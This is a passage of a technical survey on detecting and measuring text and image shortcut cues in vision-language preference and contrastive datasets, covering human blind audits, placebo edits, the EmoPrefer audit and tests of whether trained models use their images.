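A trained probe measures how well a cue predicts the label, but a developer still has to identify the cue and check whether the labels are correct. Reading a sample of pairs helps with both. A reader soon notices if rejected answers tend to end with a needless remark, or if captions from one source lack a full stop. COCO's captions don't all end with a full stop, so Miranda and colleagues standardised the capitalisation and final punctuation of every caption in BiVLC. Otherwise, formatting differences could have distinguished the human captions from ChatGPT's.

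Human readers miss other cues. Nobody reading 50 pairs will notice that a word occurs in 6% of the chosen responses and 9% of the rejected ones, but a model trained on 50,000 pairs can learn the difference. Faint compression traces are also hard to see. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that they removed only two biases from SugarCrepe, both human-interpretable, and that others may be "beyond human comprehension".

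Their own ratings show how a favourable human judgement can mislead. A rater compared 100 false captions to which ChatGPT had added something with 100 older ones made by negation. The rater judged that the ChatGPT captions made more sense in 26 cases and the older ones in 1, and called the other 73 ties. Yet the best blind captioner that Udandarao and colleagues later trained picked the true caption in 97.8% of the pairs with an added object. The rater had compared false captions only with each other, so the ratings did not test whether a false caption stands out beside a true one.

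### Guessing with part of the example hidden

Giving people the same task as the probe is more informative. They see the two texts of a pair in random order, without the image, and guess which one was rejected. If the pair has two images for one text, they see only the images. Afterwards they see the whole example and check that the chosen item fits and the rejected one does not. Someone who has seen the whole example can no longer guess blind, so the blind rounds must come first or go to different people.

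The guessers should practise on some labelled pairs, because a model in training also receives labels. Otherwise they will judge by plausibility and may miss a cue that contradicts it, as with SugarCrepe's added objects. It also helps to ask for a reason with each guess, because a developer can test one like "the wrong one mentions more objects" by counting objects in the full dataset.

*The BLA Benchmark* (2023) tests whether models understand basic sentence constructions. For each of three constructions, three of the paper's authors judged the sentences that accompanied 50 random images. Their majority verdict was right more than 85% of the time, which supports the labels. Text-only language models did no better than chance, which suggests that the wording does not reveal which sentences are correct.

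High human accuracy with the image is weak evidence that the negatives are well worded. Hsieh and colleagues found that people scored 97% to 100% on SugarCrepe's seven types of negative, but also 95% to 100% on negatives made with the older rule-based methods, which are often odd enough to reject without the image.

### What 100 or 200 pairs can show

Suppose people guess blind on 200 pairs and get 124 right, or 62%. The standard error, calculated with the same formula as for a probe, is about 3.4 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 55% to 69%. This result is unlikely to be luck, because it lies 3.4 standard errors above the 50% expected from chance. But the sample is too small to show whether the cue is slight or serious.

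With 108 correct guesses, or 54%, the interval would run from about 47% to 61%. That is compatible with no cue, or with a cue that gives the right answer 60% of the time. Narrowing the interval to 3 points on either side takes about 1,070 pairs, and at that size a trained probe is usually cheaper. Human guessing is therefore better for identifying cues than for ruling them out. Adding guessers helps less than adding pairs, since the same pairs tend to mislead everyone.

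A different calculation applies when people look for faults and find none. If a fraction $f$ of the pairs is faulty, the chance that $n$ random pairs contain no fault is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest fault rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 100 clean pairs, $f$ is just under 3%. At that rate, a dataset of 80,000 pairs could contain nearly 2,400 faulty ones. If the 100 pairs cover five types of edit equally, each type has only 20 clean pairs, so the fault rate for any one type could still be about 14%.

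### Rejected items that are true

The most damaging fault is a false negative, which is a rejected text that is true of the image or a rejected image that fits the text. The rejected caption about the man and the girl on the sofa is an example if the child in the photograph is a girl. Training on such a pair lowers the score the model gives to a correct description.

DPO makes this worse because it weights each pair in an update by $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$. Suppose the model ranks every correctly labelled pair correctly by a margin of 2, so each has a weight of about 0.12. In a false negative both responses are true, so a well-grounded model may score them equally, which gives the pair a weight of 0.5. If 3% of the pairs are false negatives, they supply about 11% of the total weight, and this share grows as the model's margin on the correctly labelled pairs increases.

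For *VALSE*, three annotators saw each image with its true and altered captions, one above the other and with the differing words in bold. They did not know which was which, and the true caption came first half the time. An example passed if at least two of the three judged that only the true caption described the image accurately. Overall, 87.7% passed, but the rate ranged from 77.3% to 94.6% between sets of examples. All three annotators agreed on 73.6%. Some failures may be due to poor captions or unclear images rather than false negatives.

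*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) gives a more recent example of checking answers against images. Annotators saw an image, a question and a model's proposed answer, marked the answer correct or incorrect, and supplied a better one where necessary. Two or three people judged each of 2,160 items and agreed 98.3% of the time. The agreement coefficient, which corrects for chance, was 0.86. Such coefficients have the form

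$$\frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. The figures imply a $p_e$ of about 88%, because when most answers are right, two people who mark nearly everything correct will usually agree. Showing the proposed answer may also encourage annotators to accept it, a risk that *VALSE* avoided by hiding which caption was the true one.

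Generated images need to be checked against both the negative caption and the original one. Miranda and colleagues ran two rounds of checks and included the original caption only in the second. In the first round, pairs of annotators judged whether any of the generated pictures was acceptable, and their average agreement coefficient was only 0.49. That round reduced 7,512 examples to 5,382. The second removed another 2,449, nearly half of those left, because their pictures were unsuitable as negatives. For instance, a picture of balloons floating above a motorcycle still fits a caption that mentions only the motorcycle.

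### Acceptance rates for different edits

Image generators fail much more often at some edits than at others. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini to produce images that conflict with models' training priors, such as a three-legged peacock or a diamond-shaped stop sign. Two annotators saw each image with a question and the possible answers, without being told which answer was intended. The researchers kept an image only if both annotators chose the intended answer and found the image quality acceptable.

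| What the edit changes | Candidates | Accepted | Acceptance rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 133 | 120 | 90.2 |
| Colour | 135 | 120 | 88.9 |
| Direction an object faces | 158 | 80 | 50.6 |
| Spatial relation | 208 | 80 | 38.5 |
| Number of legs | 302 | 110 | 36.4 |
| All | 936 | 510 | 54.5 |

The rejection rates are not false-negative rates, because a rejection may mean a wrong number of legs but may also mean blur or a visible editing boundary. Still, Wang, Wu and colleagues think the pattern is consistent with generators tending to produce familiar arrangements. If so, a failed edit will often still show roughly what the original caption describes, which makes it a false negative.

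The published counts for BiVLC imply a similar spread. About 73% of SugarCrepe's examples with a replaced object survived the two rounds of checking by Miranda and colleagues, compared with 33% of those with a replaced relation and 19% of those with an added object.

An overall fault rate is therefore of little use. Suppose 90% of a dataset's edits change colours and 10% change counts, with the acceptance rates in the table. A random sample of 100 would contain about ten counting edits, of which perhaps six would fail. Six failures out of ten is compatible with a true failure rate from 26% to 88%. It is better to check equal numbers from each category and weight the results by each category's share of the dataset.

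Removing bad images also changes the mix of edit types. Edits to the number of legs made up 32% of the candidates in the table but only 22% of the accepted images. A developer who wants a model to learn counting has to generate more candidates with leg-count edits.

### Regenerated photographs and placebo edits

Even when every label is correct, an altered image may carry traces of the tool that edited it. *CF-VLM*, by Zhang and colleagues, has this problem because it compares generated pictures with photographs from the web. Wang, Wu and colleagues compared accuracy on ordinary and altered images, and put the ordinary images through Gemini as well to avoid this problem.

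For counting, direction and spatial relations, Gemini was asked to reproduce an existing image with the same objects, background, lighting and camera angle. The property being tested also had to stay the same, so that the correct answer did not change. For colour and shape, Gemini generated the ordinary images from scratch. Both kinds of image then went through the same human checks and were reduced to 512 by 512 pixels. A difference in accuracy between them can no longer arise simply because one kind was generated and the other photographed.

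The match is not perfect. Gemini generated an ordinary frog in one pass, but an altered frog went through Gemini a second time to change its colour, and the extra pass may leave a trace.

A placebo edit removes this difference too. The same program makes a similar edit that leaves the label unchanged. If the caption is "a red car beside a bench", turning the car blue makes the picture a negative, while turning the bench green is a placebo edit because the caption does not mention the bench's colour. The two edits should affect areas of similar size and use the same kind of instruction, and the program should save both results in the same format. A person still has to check that the caption remains true after the placebo edit.

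With the original, the placebo and the negative in hand, an image-only probe or a group of human guessers can make three comparisons.

| Images compared | What differs between them | Meaning of a score above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Original and placebo | traces of editing and an irrelevant detail | editing is recognisable even when the caption stays true |
| Original and negative | traces of editing and the relevant detail | a model could find the label without the text |
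| Placebo and negative | which detail changed | the content of the negative gives it away |

If a probe scored 88%, 90% and 56% on these comparisons, the 90% score would come almost entirely from traces of editing. An image-only model would then have little to exploit if the placebo images were used as positives.

The same approach works for text. A developer who asks a language model to insert an error into a correct answer can also ask it to replace a detail with another true one. If the model adds irrelevant description in both cases, as GPT-4V often did when it wrote POVID's rejected responses, that description no longer distinguishes the rejected response.

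Placebo edits do not hide implausible content. A pink frog still looks unusual, however carefully the developer edits the green one. In the direction task of Wang, Wu and colleagues, all the altered objects face up or down and none of the ordinary ones do, so an image-only model could separate them perfectly. They point out that the task therefore can't distinguish a general weakness with rare orientations from expectations about particular objects.

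### The EmoPrefer audit

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance*, combined several of these controls in an audit of EmoPrefer. Each EmoPrefer example has a video clip of a person and two machine-written descriptions of the person's emotions, and people chose the better description. Nobody inserted errors into the rejected descriptions, so a description may be true even though people preferred the other one.

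The audit focused on the newer version of the dataset, which has 2,096 pairs, each judged by one person. Seven models wrote the descriptions, and the two in each pair always came from different models. Dropping ties left 1,625 pairs.

They trained a logistic regression that received only the lengths of the two descriptions and the names of the models that wrote them. For comparison, they fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter judges. One received only the descriptions, and the other also received video frames and audio. The scores below are weighted F1, which combines precision and recall for each of the two possible answers and is not the same as accuracy.

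| Predictor | All 1,625 pairs | 310 pairs of similar length | 552 pairs that contradict the win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 56.1 | 40.0 | 18.8 |
| Generator | 65.5 | 63.6 | 6.5 |
| Length and generator | 65.8 | 64.4 | 9.8 |
| Text judge | 66.5 | 65.6 | 20.4 |
| Audio-visual judge, 12 frames | 66.8 | 65.3 | 27.5 |
| Content score from text, after decorrelation | 50.5 | 50.5 | 52.9 |

Predicting from length and generator together scored 65.8, only a point below the audio-visual judge's 66.8. The judges did not receive the generators' names, but they could have inferred them from the writing. A simple classifier based on words and word pairs identified the generator of 99.5% of the descriptions, compared with 14.3% for guessing. Knowing the generator helps because the generators' win rates ranged from 32% to 79%. A rule that always picks the generator with the higher win rate agrees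 with 66% of the human labels.

Length was not the main cue. In the 310 pairs where the lengths differ by less than 15% of the longer description, a predictor using length alone scored 40.0, but the other scores barely changed. Video and audio brought no detectable gain in these pairs either. Only the text judge was right on 38 pairs, and only the audio-visual judge was right on 37. With so few pairs, a real difference of about 5 points in either direction is still possible. The two judges are also different models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing the video.

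#### Pairs that contradict the win rates

The last column of the table contains only pairs in which people preferred the description from the generator with the lower win rate. To avoid circularity, Yang, Ma and colleagues calculated the win rates from other parts of the data. A rule based only on win rates always scores zero on these pairs, while random guessing would score about 50. The text judge chose the description from the generator with the higher win rate on 80% of them, and the audio-visual judge did so on 73%.

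The audio-visual judge's higher score in this column is weak evidence that it used the video. Its overall score is almost the same as the text judge's, so it must have lost on the other pairs roughly what it gained here. It followed the win rates less closely without becoming noticeably more accurate.

Wrong labels are also overrepresented among the pairs that contradict the win-rate rule. Suppose 10% of all labels are random mistakes and the rule agrees with 70% of the correct labels. It would then agree with 66% of the recorded labels, which matches the observed figure, and about a fifth of the contradicting pairs would be mislabelled. Even a perfect judge would be marked wrong on those mislabelled pairs. This could explain a somewhat lower score on the contradicting pairs, but not scores of 20 to 30.

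The method works only if the cue sometimes points to the rejected response. In POVID, the chosen response is usually shorter, so a developer can test a model on the pairs where the chosen response is longer. Authorship can't be tested this way because every rejected response contains GPT-4V's changes.

#### Shuffled and swapped identities

To check that the generator's identity drove the simple predictor, Yang, Ma and colleagues shuffled the identities relative to the preference labels and trained it again. The generator-only version's score fell from 65.5 to 47.3. They also swapped the two generators' names in each test pair without retraining the combined predictor, which reversed 45% of its decisions. Swapping the lengths reversed 32%. These experiments show what the predictor relied on, but not why people preferred one description over the other.

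#### Removing length and win rate from the score

The researchers then looked for a useful signal that remained after removing these cues. They trained a reward model whose score for a description is the sum of three parts, $r = r_C + r_L + r_G$, for content, length and generator. Besides the usual preference loss, training minimised

$$\big(|\mathrm{corr}(r_C,\text{length})| - \mathrm{corr}(r_L,\text{length})\big) + \big(|\mathrm{corr}(r_C,\text{win rate})| - \mathrm{corr}(r_G,\text{win rate})\big).$$

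Here corr is the correlation within a batch, and the win rate is for the generator that wrote the description. The two terms with absolute values discourage the content score from correlating with length or win rate, and the two subtracted terms encourage the remaining scores to correlate with them instead. At test time the researchers used only the content score.

With text alone, this score fell from 61.3 to 50.5, close to chance, after the decorrelation. For a version with video and audio, it fell from 58.2 to 46.2. That version scored 58.4 on the pairs that contradict the win rates, but Yang, Ma and colleagues attribute this to the model now tending to choose against the win rates.

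They also warn that decorrelation may remove real signs of quality that vary with style. If one generator describes emotions more accurately than the others, it deserves its high win rate, and a content score made uncorrelated with win rate loses that information. The audit therefore proves that a predictor can match the fine-tuned judges without checking either description against the video, but not that the annotators judged by style.

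More careful labelling would not have been enough. An older version of EmoPrefer contains only pairs on which all three annotators agreed. Length alone and generator alone each score 79.7 on it, and it has only two generators and one pair of similar length, so the two cues cannot be separated. The preference for certain generators also does not depend on training with these labels. Qwen2.5-Omni, the audio-visual base model for one of the judges, scored 64.3 before any training on EmoPrefer and followed the win rates on 64% of the contradicting pairs.

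### Software that names the differences

The audit tested cues that the researchers already suspected. Other methods search for differences and describe them in words.

*Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents VisDiff, a method for describing how two sets of images differ. A vision-language model captions 20 random images from each set, and GPT-4 uses the captions to propose descriptions that fit one set better than the other. CLIP then scores every image in both sets against each proposal, and the program ranks the proposals by how well their scores separate the sets. The process repeats with new samples so that the result doesn't depend on one small selection.

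On 50 pairs of image sets with subtle known differences, such as people practising yoga in the mountains and people meditating there, the program's top proposal earned 61% of the possible credit for matching the known difference. The best of its top five proposals earned 80%. A developer could give the program the chosen images as one set and the rejected images as the other. It might return "cartoon-like pictures" or "objects in unusual places", but it is unlikely to find compression or faint noise, because captions seldom mention them.

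For text, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, convert the two responses in each pair into numerical vectors and subtract one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents each input with only a few active features, then learns 32 features that capture recurring differences. About four are active in a typical pair. A language model describes each feature after reading five pairs in which it is strong. To test a description, another model applies it to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the description only if the results agree with the feature's values better than chance.

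A logistic regression then estimates which features predict people's choices, holding length constant. In data from LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots, responses that refused a request won 31 percentage points less often, and those with headings, lists or bold type won 19 points more often. Across seven text datasets, the features captured 67% of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over chance. Movva and colleagues distinguish features that differ within pairs from those that also predict the label. Developers can look for the first kind before they pay for labels.

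The method was not designed for images, but it can be applied to the responses in a vision-language dataset. It never receives the picture, so it works as a blind probe with named features, which suits the purpose here. Alternatively, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) condenses a preference dataset into a short list of written principles, which can also expose annotators' biases.

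Movva and colleagues treat their descriptions as a starting point and recommend reading pairs with a range of feature values to find out what a feature really covers. Any search through many possible differences will turn up some that fit by chance. A developer can guard against this by looking for differences in one half of the dataset and measuring how well each one predicts the label in the other half.

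## Whether the trained model ignores the image

A probe can show that a dataset contains a cue, but a model trained on that dataset may not have learned to rely on it. Finding out requires experiments on the trained model, which can test whether the training images contributed to what the model learned and, separately, whether its answers depend on the image it receives. A model may learn nothing from its training images and still depend on the image it receives whenever it answers.

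### DPO without the images

In 2024, Wang and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on this question. They used DPO to train two copies of Bunny-v1.0-3B, an open model with three billion parameters, on the same 10,000 preference pairs from Silkie, but removed every image for one copy. They tested both on MMHalBench, where GPT-4 rates the answers. The copy trained without images scored about the same as the other, or slightly higher.

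The images in those pairs therefore had no detectable benefit on this test. This fits the later finding that text alone predicts the labels in this dataset almost as well as text and image together. But even ordinary DPO raised Bunny's score only from 2.11 to 2.28 on the test's 96 questions. If the scores of individual answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average has a standard error of about 0.2. Comparing the models question by question would be more precise, but a test that can hardly distinguish ordinary DPO from no training is poorly suited to comparing two versions of DPO. AMBER, which has 1,000 images, would be a better choice. On that test, ordinary DPO lowered Bunny's share of hallucinating responses from 64.9% to 58.9%.

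The experiment also does not show that the trained model ignores images when it answers. Wang and colleagues think DPO may increase that tendency, and they give examples in which the DPO-trained model accepts a false claim in the question or makes an educated guess. Measuring the tendency would require testing the model before and after training with the images removed or swapped.

### Blind training with reinforcement learning

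No one appears to have rerun this experiment directly on a newer model. The closest counterpart, *Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), uses reinforcement learning instead of DPO. The model produces several answers to each question, a program scores them against the known answer, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open vision-language model, on geometry problems with diagrams. They varied what came with each question in training, then tested every version with and without the diagrams.

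| Supplied with the question in training | Gain, tested with diagrams (points) | Gain, tested without an image (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Diagram | +23.8 | +3.6 |
| Text derived from the diagram | +17.1 | +3.7 |
| Nothing | +13.7 | +4.4 |
| Gray rectangle | +12.5 | +3.2 |

Before training, the model solved 17.5% of the problems with diagrams and 6.8% without. Training without any visual information produced more than half of the full gain. For the 7-billion-parameter version, training with gray rectangles produced 78% of the gain (95% interval 64% to 92%). Learning the expected answer format does not explain this, because training without visual information still produced just over half of the gain on the 497 questions for which the untrained model already gave a readable answer.

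The right-hand column shows why a blind-training result does not prove that a model ignores images. The versions trained blind improved by more than 12 points when tested with diagrams, but by less than 5 when tested without them. They had become better at solving problems with a diagram even though they had not learned this from diagrams, and Bunny may have done the same.

Ye and colleagues also built a task in which the text gives no clue to the answer. Each example is a plot of labelled points with a question, such as what the x-coordinate of the lowest point is. The same question is paired with a second plot that has a different answer. Thirty training steps raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on new, more crowded plots from 42.5% to 74.0%. A version trained on gray rectangles instead of plots barely improved, and across four repetitions the version trained on real plots stayed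 about 35 points ahead. When the researchers replaced the test plots with gray rectangles, accuracy fell to zero.

Another version of the experiment kept the plots but added a caption from which the model could read the answer. The images, rewards and amount of training stayed the same. Tested on plots alone, this model gained 12.0 points, compared with 32.3 for the model trained without captions. This is the most direct evidence that a text shortcut can hinder a model from learning a visual skill, because the images were available throughout. However, the plots were synthetic, and the caption was accurate information in the prompt, not an accidental trace in a rejected response.

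### Reward models on other datasets

Li, Wen and colleagues tested whether reward models trained with images still relied on text. They evaluated each of their three models on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on pairs from the other two. Average accuracy was 91.4% on the model's own dataset and 68.1% on the others. The model trained on VLFeedback transferred relatively well, but it still lost 18.1 points on RLHF-V.

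Such a drop can have several causes, among them that the datasets reward somewhat different things. To find out how much the drop has to do with text cues, Li, Wen and colleagues define a measure called Shortcut-Failure Degradation. They train a second reward model on the same dataset, from the same starting weights, but without images. This text-only model then judges the pairs of another dataset, which divides them into a set $S$ that it gets right and a set $F$ that it gets wrong. The measure is the difference in accuracy, between these two sets, of the model that does receive images:

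$$\text{SFD} = \text{Acc}_{\text{with images}}(S) - \text{Acc}_{\text{with images}}(F).$$

A model that judged every pair correctly would have an SFD of 0, and one that always agreed with the text-only model would have an SFD of 100 points. The six transfer tests gave values from 14.2 to 57.5, with a mean of 39.5. Suppose the text-only model is right on 60% of the pairs in a new dataset and the model with images on 68.1%. With an SFD of 39.5, the model with images would be right on about 84% of the pairs in $S$ but only 44% of those in $F$, where the text cue points to the wrong answer, which is worse than guessing.

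This is evidence about use, because it concerns the judgements of a model that was given the image. But even a good judge should have a somewhat positive SFD. As in the EmoPrefer audit, wrong labels are more common where the cue fails, which here means in $F$. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong and the text-only model agrees with 60% of the correct ones. A perfect judge would then have an SFD of about 7 points. Pairs that are hard for any model will also tend to end up in $F$, and some text cues, such as an answer that doesn't address the question, are legitimate. These effects could explain the lowest of the six values more easily than the mean of 39.5. Transfer also improved when Li, Wen and colleagues gave more weight in training to pairs the text-only model found hard, which counts against these explanations.

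In a practical task, InternVL2-8B generated 64 answers to each question, and a reward model picked the one to submit.

| Reward model trained on | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| POVID | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| RLHF-V | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |

MM-Vet and LLaVA-Bench are general tests with free-form answers, and MMHal-V is a version of MMHalBench in which the judge also receives the image. All three reward models improved the hallucination score, so they still had some use despite their dependence on text. But selection with the RLHF-V model lowered the MM-Vet score by 3.5 points, and selection with the POVID model lowered the LLaVA-Bench score by 3.7.

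### Reworded captions that are still true

Rewording a caption while keeping it true can show whether a model like CLIP recognises false captions or just edited ones. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues built a large test on this idea in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*. Each of its 56,191 images comes with an original caption, a hard negative (an edited caption that is false) from an existing benchmark, and a hard positive (an edited caption that is still true).

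In about half of the examples, the edit replaces a word or phrase. The original might be "cutting board next to pan", the false version "cutting board far from pan" and the true rewording "cutting board near pan". The researchers wrote the synonyms by hand for 14 relations and 24 attributes. In the other half, the edit swaps parts of the caption. If the original is "the crouched cat and the open door", the false version is "the open cat and the crouched door" and the true rewording is "the open door and the crouched cat".

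The usual benchmark score counts how often a model ranks the original above the false caption. Kamath and colleagues add a stricter score, which requires both true captions to rank above the false one. They also measure brittleness, the share of examples in which the false caption ranks between the two true ones. These are the results for replaced words:

| Model | Original above false (%) | Both true captions above false (%) | False between the two true (%) |
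|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 50.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| CLIP | 61.6 | 46.8 | 23.2 |
| NegCLIP | 68.6 | 52.1 | 21.5 |
| SVLC | 76.6 | 44.5 | 39.9 |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6 | 48.9 | 40.1 |
| CLIP with hard negatives | 73.9 | 55.7 | 21.0 |
| CLIP with hard negatives and hard positives | 69.0 | 58.0 | 16.9 |
| People | 97 | 97 | 0 |

NegCLIP is the version of CLIP that Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned on swapped words. SVLC and DAC-LLM are versions that other researchers fine-tuned on replaced words. DAC-LLM's training also included extra captions written by a language model. Kamath and colleagues trained the two models above the bottom row themselves.

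DAC-LLM scores 26.0 points higher than CLIP on the usual measure, but only 2.1 points higher on the stricter one, which also requires the model to accept a synonym. The size of a model's drop between the two scores is hard to interpret by itself, because the stricter test is harder for every model. Even a random ranking loses 16.7 points, which is more than CLIP loses. Brittleness is easier to interpret, and it is worse for SVLC and DAC-LLM than for a random ranking.

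The similarity scores show the same pattern. On average, DAC-LLM scores the original captions 0.160, the false ones 0.134 and the true rewordings 0.131, so a harmless synonym lowers the score slightly more than an error does. CLIP's averages, in the same order, are 0.234, 0.226 and 0.229. Kamath and colleagues attribute DAC-LLM's result to fine-tuning data in which every altered caption was wrong. Some of their synonyms are odd, such as "chestnut grass" for brown grass, so the model might be penalising unusual wording in general, but it would still be responding to the text and not the image.

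Their own two models allow a cleaner comparison. Both learned from COCO captions with the same hard negatives, and one also received a true rewording of each caption. Adding the rewordings reduced brittleness from 21.0% to 16.9%, raised the stricter score by 2.3 points and lowered the usual score by 4.9 points. Part of the usual score had evidently come from detecting edits. The evidence that learning to detect one kind of edit carries over to another is weaker. Models fine-tuned on replaced words had an average brittleness of 23.2% on swapped captions, barely above CLIP's 21.7%, and models fine-tuned on swaps were less brittle than CLIP on replaced words.

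The hard-positive test changes the caption but keeps the image the same, so it measures how rewording affects a model's score, not how much the image contributes to it.

### A caption that is most probable without an image

One can measure the image's contribution by keeping the caption and changing the image. Wu, Sun and colleagues did this in *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization* with 1,000 examples from CounterCurate, a collection of image pairs that differ in a detail. They computed a model's perplexity for each caption with the matching image, a contradicting image, and no image. If the caption mentioned a dog, for instance, the contradicting image might show a cat. Average perplexity was highest with the matching image and lowest with no image, which means the model assigned the caption the highest probability when it had no image.

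The model had not yet had any contrastive training, so this result does not measure the effect of bad negatives. The image affected the caption's probability, though in the wrong direction. If the model had ignored the image, all three perplexities would have been equal.

This may have ordinary causes. A model trained as an assistant may favor longer descriptions when given a picture, which makes any short caption less probable. Most of the contrasting pictures in such collections are synthetic, so the matching and contradicting pictures may also differ in style. Perplexity also averages over every word in the caption, although only one or two depend on the detail that changed.

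A comparison of both captions with both pictures removes the general effects. For pictures $m_1$ and $m_2$ with matching captions $t_1$ and $t_2$, one computes

$$D = \log\frac{p(t_1 \mid m_1)}{p(t_1 \mid m_2)} - \log\frac{p(t_2 \mid m_1)}{p(t_2 \mid m_2)}.$$

$D$ does not change if a picture makes all captions less probable by the same factor, or if a caption is more probable by the same factor with every picture. It is zero for a model that ignores the image and positive for one that favours the correct pairings. Suppose the dog caption has a log-probability of −20 with the dog picture and −19 with the cat picture, while the cat caption has −23 with the dog picture and −21 with the cat picture. The dog caption is then less probable with the right picture, as in the experiment, but $D$ is +1. The perplexity result is therefore a warning sign, and its meaning depends on whether the average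 gave equal weight to the captions of both pictures.

### Images that the model uses but overrides

A model can also make an error that comes from a language prior without ignoring the image. In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a picture and a sentence with a missing word, such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach". The likely word is "volleyball", but in the picture the women play soccer and the men play volleyball. They selected cases that a model got wrong from the text alone, then separated those it got right when shown the picture from those where it kept its wrong answer.

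Where the error persisted despite the picture, the model Gemma 3 4B gave the right answer to 92.9% of questions like "Is soccer being played in the image?" but only 16.1% of questions like "Are the women playing volleyball?". Fang and colleagues conclude that the prior often overrides evidence that models have recognised. However, the correct answer is "yes" to the first kind of question and "no" to the second, so a model that tends to say "yes" would produce the same contrast. A constant tendency to say "yes" doesn't explain why accuracy on the second kind was 59.8% in the cases where the picture had corrected the error.

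Larger models are not reliably better at answering from the image instead of general knowledge. *VTK-Bench* (Lu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses 300 examples in which the picture, a misleading statement in the prompt and general knowledge each support a different answer. For instance, a picture might show a drone with eight propellers, where most drones have four. Most of the 11 open models tested, which had 2 to 32 billion parameters, followed general knowledge more often than the misleading statement. Within the Qwen3-VL family, the prompt misled larger models less, but errors from general knowledge did not fall steadily with size.

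Preference training can shift a model's balance between text and image without improving it. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B received conflicting evidence from a text and an image. It favoured the text by about 69 percentage points in one input order and the image by about 68 in the other, a reversal that a test using only one order would have missed. DPO on 1,834 preference pairs strengthened the model's preference for the text in the first order and slightly weakened its preference for the image in the second.

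### Why a better benchmark score need not mean better grounding

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, prove that a low training loss cannot by itself establish that a model uses its images. Their argument uses the same difference as conditional probing, except that $H$ is now the lowest average loss of any model at all and not of one family. For an answer $A$, a question $Q$ and an image $V$, a model that ignores the image falls short of the best model by at least

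$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text only}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{best}} = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q),$$

the information that the image adds once the question is known. Where the question nearly determines the answer, this number is close to zero, and training has little reason to favour the model that uses the image. More data of the same kind doesn't help.

A model can also improve its score on test questions that don't need the image by getting better at exploiting their wording. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six benchmarks without the images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. They also fine-tuned a text-only model with three billion parameters on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark. On the held-out test, it scored higher than every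 vision-language model they compared it with and higher than the radiologists.

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported much lower figures in *HumanVQA*. They tested 20 models, including recent ones such as Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 960 questions from ten benchmarks, and reduced every question to two possible answers, so guessing gives 50%. The models scored between 57% and 94% with the images and between 49% and 60% without them. Guessing on 960 questions has a standard error of 1.6 points, so the best blind score reflects a real but modest text cue.

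The two results differ partly because Asadi and colleagues divide one raw accuracy by another, which counts lucky guesses as success without the image. Ye and colleagues correct for this with

$$\rho_{\text{blind}} = \frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{image}} - c},$$

where $a_{\text{blind}}$ and $a_{\text{image}}$ are the accuracies without and with the image and $c$ is the accuracy of guessing. A model that scores 60% blind and 90% with images on two-option questions keeps 67% of its raw accuracy but only 25% of its accuracy above chance. The correction can change the comparison between benchmarks too. Qwen2.5-VL-3B appears to keep 83% of its accuracy on BLINK, a test of visual perception, and 85% on the multiple-choice part of the mathematics test MathVerse. After the correction, the figures are 27% and 66%.

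But Kang and colleagues' scores may also underestimate what a text-only model could achieve, because their models had not trained on these benchmarks. On SugarCrepe, one of the ten sources, trained blind captioners did far better.

A model that succeeds without the image could have answered from the text, but it may still use the image when one is supplied. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that a single answer is not enough to tell whether the model ignored a supplied image, so researchers compare its answers with and without one. Ahmed and colleagues also replace the image with a blank or unrelated one. The model should then say that the image does not show what the question asks about. Without training for this task, the models gave unsupported answers to between 45.0% and 88.2% of such inputs. After training that included blank and wrong images, the range was 2.9% to 18.1%, and the remaining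 failures were mostly on wrong images from the same field, such as another patient's scan. The training also led the models to decline some questions that they could have answered. For one model, that share ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% across four training runs. Learning to notice a missing or unrelated image is also easier than learning to check a detail in the right one.

Ye and colleagues found direct evidence that a model's score can rise while its grounding gets worse. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B for 400 steps on geometry problems with real diagrams, this time letting the vision encoder change as well. In two runs, accuracy on the geometry benchmark rose from 17.5% to about 44% and 45%, but the model got worse at finding a named point in a plot and reading its coordinate. The share of plot pairs it solved fell from 45.5% before training to about 41%.

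Wu and colleagues found something similar with preference data. After ordinary DPO on about 10,000 VLFeedback pairs, LLaVA-1.5's score on LLaVA-Bench rose from 61.2 to 68.1, but its share of hallucinated answers on MMHalBench also rose, from 57% to 65%.

### Relating gains to how much a benchmark depends on the image

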